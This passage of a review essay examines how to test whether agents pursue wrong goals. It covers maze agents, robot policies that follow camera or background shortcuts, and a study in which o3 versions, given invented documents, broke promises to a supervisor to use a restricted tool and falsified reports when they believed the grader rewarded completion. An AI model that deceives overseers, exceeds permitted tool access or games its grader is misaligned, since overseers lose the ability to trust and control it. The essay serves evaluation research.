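Guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always goes away from it would both score 0.69, because their choices are equally predictable from the position of the cheese. A tester therefore needs to check the direction of the effect as well as its size.

Everitt and colleagues object that measures like this mix up goal-directedness with capability. They ask how much of its ability an agent actually uses:

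(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model gets 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures blocks badly could still score 1 if it made full use of the abilities it has.

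In March and April 2025, researchers estimated the abilities of eight language models by testing each part of a task separately. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. For instance, they all measured each block fewer times when they had to build something with the blocks than when measuring was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

This measure separates what a model can do from what it tries to do, a problem that has come up repeatedly in the toy experiments. But it covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A low score might mean that the model was pursuing another goal, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that training to keep answers short could have this effect. The score can't identify the other goal.

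Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They argue, among other things, that a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something yellow. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and take it to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

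To show that goals are hard to find inside a network, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. They did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside networks, because raw weights are especially hard to interpret. Mini and colleagues found where a network represented the cheese's location by looking at its activity as it solved mazes.

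Their point about specificity is stronger, but the experiments are still useful. A tester can't establish an agent's goal in every detail, but can still show that "move right" predicts what the agent does at a permeable wall and "reach the wall" doesn't. Brown and Young could likewise predict most of their agents' choices between pairs of objects without determining the agents' exact goals.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both an agent's behaviour and its internal activity. The agent, a fairly small language model called GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid presented as text. It always succeeded on grids where it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, 97.2% of its moves were still optimal, but it picked up the useless key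 in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction identified around 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many mistakes may therefore have come from a wrong map rather than a wrong goal. But some wrong moves would be right on the reconstructed grid by chance, because two of the four directions on an open grid often lead towards the goal.

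It is also unclear whether the agent uses the map that the researchers reconstructed. When they altered a single layer at the positions in the text where they had read the map, the agent's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either where the grid appeared or just before the agent gave its move.

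## Applying the test to robot policies and language models

The maze experiments separated features that had occurred together in training and measured whether the agent was still skilled. Several recent robot studies also separate such features, but fewer check whether the robot is still skilled, because researchers usually report only how often it completed the task they gave it.

### Two bags and two cameras

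In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) made a correlated split with a real robot arm. A tissue bag and a snack bag lay on a table. In 20 demonstrations, the instruction was to put the tissue bag on a plate, and a camera on the left recorded the images. In another 20, the instruction named the snack bag, and a camera on the right recorded them. They used these demonstrations to fine-tune π0, a policy that turns images and a written instruction into arm movements. π0 had already trained on large collections of robot data. The researchers then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials for each condition.

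The robot completed the instructed task in 20% of these trials. People also watched a video of each trial and gave it a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its aim was unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, successfully or not. The average score was 0.6. If all the successful trials scored 0, the robot clearly went for the wrong bag in 40% to 60% of trials, depending on how many were unclear.

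So the robot often attempted the wrong task. The scores don't show how often it completed that task, because a robot that reached for the wrong bag and dropped it would also score 1. Both bags were on the table throughout, so the robot could have completed the wrong task, and counting how often the wrong bag ended up on the plate would have shown how often it did.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues also asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes, to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently performed "pick up the coke", a task from a different part of the collection. This looks like competent pursuit of the wrong task, but the example is an illustration, and they report no success rate for it.

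The researchers' controlled simulations are less suited to showing competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. The scene contained only one bowl, so a robot that followed the camera angle would reach for the bowl's position in the other task. Even a skilled robot could not complete that task, because there was nothing there to pick up.

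These simulations show how one kind of failure can turn into another. As Xing and colleagues made the training data more varied, the policies stopped following the camera angle before they began to succeed at the intended task, so for a while they did neither. A tester who tracked only how often the policies followed the camera angle would have seen steady improvement while the robot still failed every trial.

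### Measuring variety and fragmentation

Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets, each with its own robots, rooms and cameras. To measure the variety within one of them, Xing and colleagues used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. For two images u and v drawn at random from the same dataset, they define

diversity = 1 / E[e^(−t‖u − v‖²)],

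where E is the average over pairs and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. *Disparity* uses the same formula with u and v drawn from different datasets. The ratio of disparity to diversity measures fragmentation, and it is high when the datasets form tight, separate clusters.

The robot datasets, including a recent one designed for variety, were several orders of magnitude less diverse than ordinary image collections. The exponential in the diversity measure exaggerates this gap. With t = 20, as in the paper, and all pairs equally far apart, a thousandfold difference in diversity corresponds to a difference of only 0.35 in squared distance, which can range from 0 to 4. The lack of task overlap between datasets is easier to interpret. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset.

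They also derive how strongly an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera angle, goes with a relevant factor u, such as the task. For two equally large datasets with no shared values of either factor, and with the factors independent inside each dataset, the normalized mutual information is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of both factors in both datasets, in bits. With one task and one camera angle per dataset, C = 0 and the result is 1, so each factor completely determines the other. With five equally common tasks per dataset, C = 2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 4.64 and the result is 0.46.

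In both cases, the camera angle identifies which dataset an image came from. But in the second case this leaves five possible tasks, so a policy that looked only at the camera angle would often be wrong in training. Variety helps when it makes the proxy less useful, but it can also make the proxy more useful. When the researchers gave each of ten tasks its own camera angle, the data had more angles, but each one again identified a single task, and one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

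On the real robot, adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, worked best. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. In the other 25% of trials, the robot attempted the right task but failed, which is a capability failure. Computer-generated views from the opposite camera helped less, with a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success.

### The same low score for opposite reasons

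In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied *vision-language-action models*, policies like π0 that build on a network pretrained on images and text. They report the scores closest to the three used in the mazes: success on the training pairings, success on crossed pairings, and the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the visual cue.

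Their tests used three set-ups:

- In the bowl simulation, each of two tasks had its own camera angle, as in Xing and colleagues' experiments.
- In the cube simulation, a two-armed robot had to put a cube on a mat to the left or right, using the arm on that side. A brown background went with left and a white one with right.
- On a real two-armed robot, a purple cup went with the left target and a green cup with the right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay behind the purple cup.

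The table shows some of the results, in percent, before any attempt to fix the problem. SmolVLA is a much smaller model than π0, and SmolVLA-V1 is a variant built on an older image-and-text network. The last column is the remainder, since a trial can't count as both a success and a shortcut.

| Test | Model | Training pairings: success | Crossed: success | Crossed: attempts the cue's task | Crossed: neither |
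|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Bowl | SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Cube | π0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cube | SmolVLA | 98 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95 | 77.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 25 |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the cube test, both models did well on the training pairings and nearly always failed the crossed ones, so success rates alone don't show how their failures differed. π0 always used the arm that matched the background, while SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA's failures look like a loss of capability, because it either used the correct arm and failed to place the cube or never got that far.

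The π0 result is good, though not quite complete, evidence of competent pursuit of the wrong task. A trial counts as a shortcut when the gripper that closes nearest the cube belongs to the wrong arm, whatever happens next. Since π0 succeeded in 94% of trials on the training pairings, it probably put many cubes on the wrong mat, but Gerigk and colleagues don't report how many. The bowl test gives weaker evidence, because closing the gripper nearer the wrong location doesn't require much skill.

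SmolVLA's results with the cup and towel are mixed, like those of the mouse that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

The researchers also looked for the preference inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity for each training pairing, which gave two reference points. For a crossed pairing, one reference point shares its instruction and the other shares its visual cue. The *action margin* of a crossed example with activity h is

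m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

If h is at distance 3 from the task's reference point and 1 from the cue's, and those points are 4 apart, then the margin is m = (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A positive margin means the activity is closer to the cue's reference point than to the task's. Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation, the margin closely tracked the rate of shortcuts (rank correlation 0.83), and it can be computed from just the first image of each episode. But it doesn't measure skill, and a robot whose activity matches the instruction may still drop the cube.

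Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features, and trains the visual part of the model to make that classifier fail. The image becomes a less stable cue to the task, so the policy relies more on the instruction. In the bowl test, π0's success on crossed pairings rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. A simple decoder could still identify the task from the images afterwards, so the cue remained but no longer controlled the robot's choice.

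This doesn't show that the original π0 could have followed the instruction, because scrubbing ran from the start of policy training and so produced a different policy. Briefly retraining the original policy on crossed pairings would be a better test.

### The book on the shelf

The bookshelf task is harder to classify. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take a particular book from a shelf. The robot had to pull the book out vertically if another book lay on top of it, but could otherwise pull it out horizontally. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement appeared more often with a certain background colour. The correlation was only partial, so background alone would sometimes have given the wrong answer in training.

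In the test trials, the background was always white, which had been paired with pulling horizontally in training. The robot succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 63%. The researchers report that it often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, which made that book fall.

Those failures took some skill, since the robot had to find the target book and pull it out. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 14 failures were of this kind. It is also debatable whether the robot was pursuing a wrong goal, since it went for the right book and its mistake was in how it removed it. One could call the proxy "pull horizontally when the background is white", but that sounds more like a rule for choosing a movement than an outcome the robot was trying to reach.

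Because the background was fixed, the robot may instead have come to favour horizontal pulls everywhere, which would have produced the same failure. Repeating the same arrangements of books against the other background would distinguish the two explanations.

A second experiment gives some support to the idea that the background caused the first policy's errors. Agia and colleagues estimated how each demonstration had affected the robot's success and filtered out the harmful ones, many of which combined a white background with a horizontal pull. A policy trained on the remaining data succeeded in 84% of trials. However, the filtering also reduced the number of horizontal pulls, so the published data leave the case unsettled. They show a competent but wrong movement in some trials, but not how often it happened or whether the background caused it every time.

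They also trained a classifier to tell failed trials from successful ones, and its predictions of failure seemed to depend on the stacked book. The stacked book was correlated with failure in these trials, but the robot failed because of how it responded to the book. Testers therefore can't identify the cue that misled the robot just by finding what failed trials have in common.

Their recycling-bin task shows that a robot can move coherently and still fail without pursuing a wrong goal. The robot could tuck the bin under a shelf-like receptacle by sliding it or by picking it up and placing it, and two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed how weight was distributed in the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot couldn't see this change, and it slid the bin and failed every time. This is a capability failure because the robot was still trying to do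 the intended task, but with a method that no longer worked.

Many robot studies provide even less evidence about why a policy failed. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one policy picked up a toy in 55% of trials in familiar surroundings and 0% with a new background. The researchers attribute such drops to shortcuts, but the success rates don't show whether the robot reached for something else, froze or missed the toy. The backgrounds were also new, so the test didn't consist only of familiar features in new combinations.

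### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

A language model can try to satisfy its developers or the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two goals apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

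They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the documents implied the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and didn't show any AI acting on it.

The test was a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could then keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

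| Version of o3 | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. The early version showed the same tendency, but much more weakly. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

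### How this differs from a correlated split

In a correlated split, the experimenter chooses new images in which two features no longer agree. Here, the features are what the grader wants and what the developers want, and the researchers made them disagree by changing what the model believed about them. The two copies correspond to the off-diagonal cells of a two-by-two grid, where the features disagree.

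Stating these wishes in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might not believe them or might recognise a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer looked like the intended behaviour, but it was pursuing the proxy. A maze agent that heads for a line cannot guess what the experimenter wants to see.

The researchers also had to give the model beliefs about both parties. In early experiments, they changed its beliefs about only one. After a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law favoured a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must favour that style too. Teaching the model that the two parties have opposing preferences prevents this inference.

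They repeated the comparison with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or in a single expression. If R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate of style f when the grader wants it and the developers want the alternative, the gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A model that always uses the same style gets a gap of zero, so the measure excludes fixed habits. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, which makes differences near 0% and 100% count for more. On that scale, the gap in the promise test would be about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

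As with a classifier that has only two classes, the gap can't show how often the model follows either party. Suppose one model follows the grader in 60% of cases and the developers in 40%, while another follows the grader in 20% and otherwise picks a style at random. Both use the grader's preferred style 60% of the time and have a gap of 20 points, although the second never follows the developers.

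Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader rose during o3's training, while gaps between other parties changed much less. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader slightly on three of four tests. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests when another organisation trained it. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

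### What stands in for skill

For coding style, the researchers discarded garbled answers and those without a valid solution, but the trend was the same when they included the garbled ones. The remaining answers show at least that the model could still write code. Valid answers may still contain errors, so the share of programs that work before and after the document training would be a better measure.

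In the promise test, breaking the promise shows some skill, because the model has to obtain access and then use the tool. Keeping it is weaker evidence of skill, since a model too confused to use the tool would also keep the promise. General damage from the document training is still unlikely to explain the late version's results, because both copies had the same kind of training and one of them broke the promise 87% of the time. But the researchers did not broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated prompts, so they can't rule out other side effects.

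The early version's small gap is ambiguous in the same way as the result for the maze agent that might not have seen the red line. The early version may have been less inclined to satisfy the grader, or it may have failed to recall what the documents said. All versions remembered the documents well when asked directly, but during the tests the late version mentioned them more often in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the coding-style analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, but on ten of the tests this filter left at most 1.1% of the early version's answers.

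The promise test is the best evidence here that a system was competently pursuing something other than what its developers wanted. It doesn't quite fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, in which good behaviour breaks down under new conditions, because the late version broke its promise about as often before it had trained on any documents. The experiment shows that the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, but not whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

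### What does not carry over from the toy tests

A tester can list the factors in a small system's training data, but nobody has such a list for a million robot episodes or the text that a language model learns from. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, the background changed over time as people moved around, and the tasks changed over the same period, so the two became correlated without anyone planning it. Xing and colleagues showed that policies rely on shortcuts, but did not identify the specific ones that policies learn from the full collection. A tester also often can't confirm that a combination is new to a pretrained model.

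Without a list of factors, the tester can't list every proxy. This matters most for trials in which the system does neither the intended task nor the expected wrong one. In a small maze, the tester can check a few other destinations. But a robot in a kitchen or a model writing a program could be pursuing any of a vast number of goals, and skilful pursuit of an unlisted one can look like a capability failure. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They acknowledge that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have a stronger influence than the grader.

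Retraining is the other obstacle. Researchers could train hundreds of maze agents with different seeds, but in Tong and colleagues' experiments, one training run of π0 took about 50 hours on eight high-end processors, so a hundred runs would take 40,000 processor-hours. Gerigk and colleagues used three seeds in simulation and one on the real robot, which is too few to detect uncommon outcomes. Results varied even across those three seeds. In the bowl test, one variant of SmolVLA had an average shortcut rate of 17% with a standard deviation of 28 points, about what one would see if the rate were near 50% in one run and near zero in the other two.

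The o3 results come from a single reinforcement learning run. Højmark and colleagues repeated the document training five times on a smaller model, and the results differed by only 4 to 6 percentage points. But all five repeats started from the same model and shared most of their documents, so they provide little evidence about whether a second o3, trained from a different seed, would have come to side with its grader.
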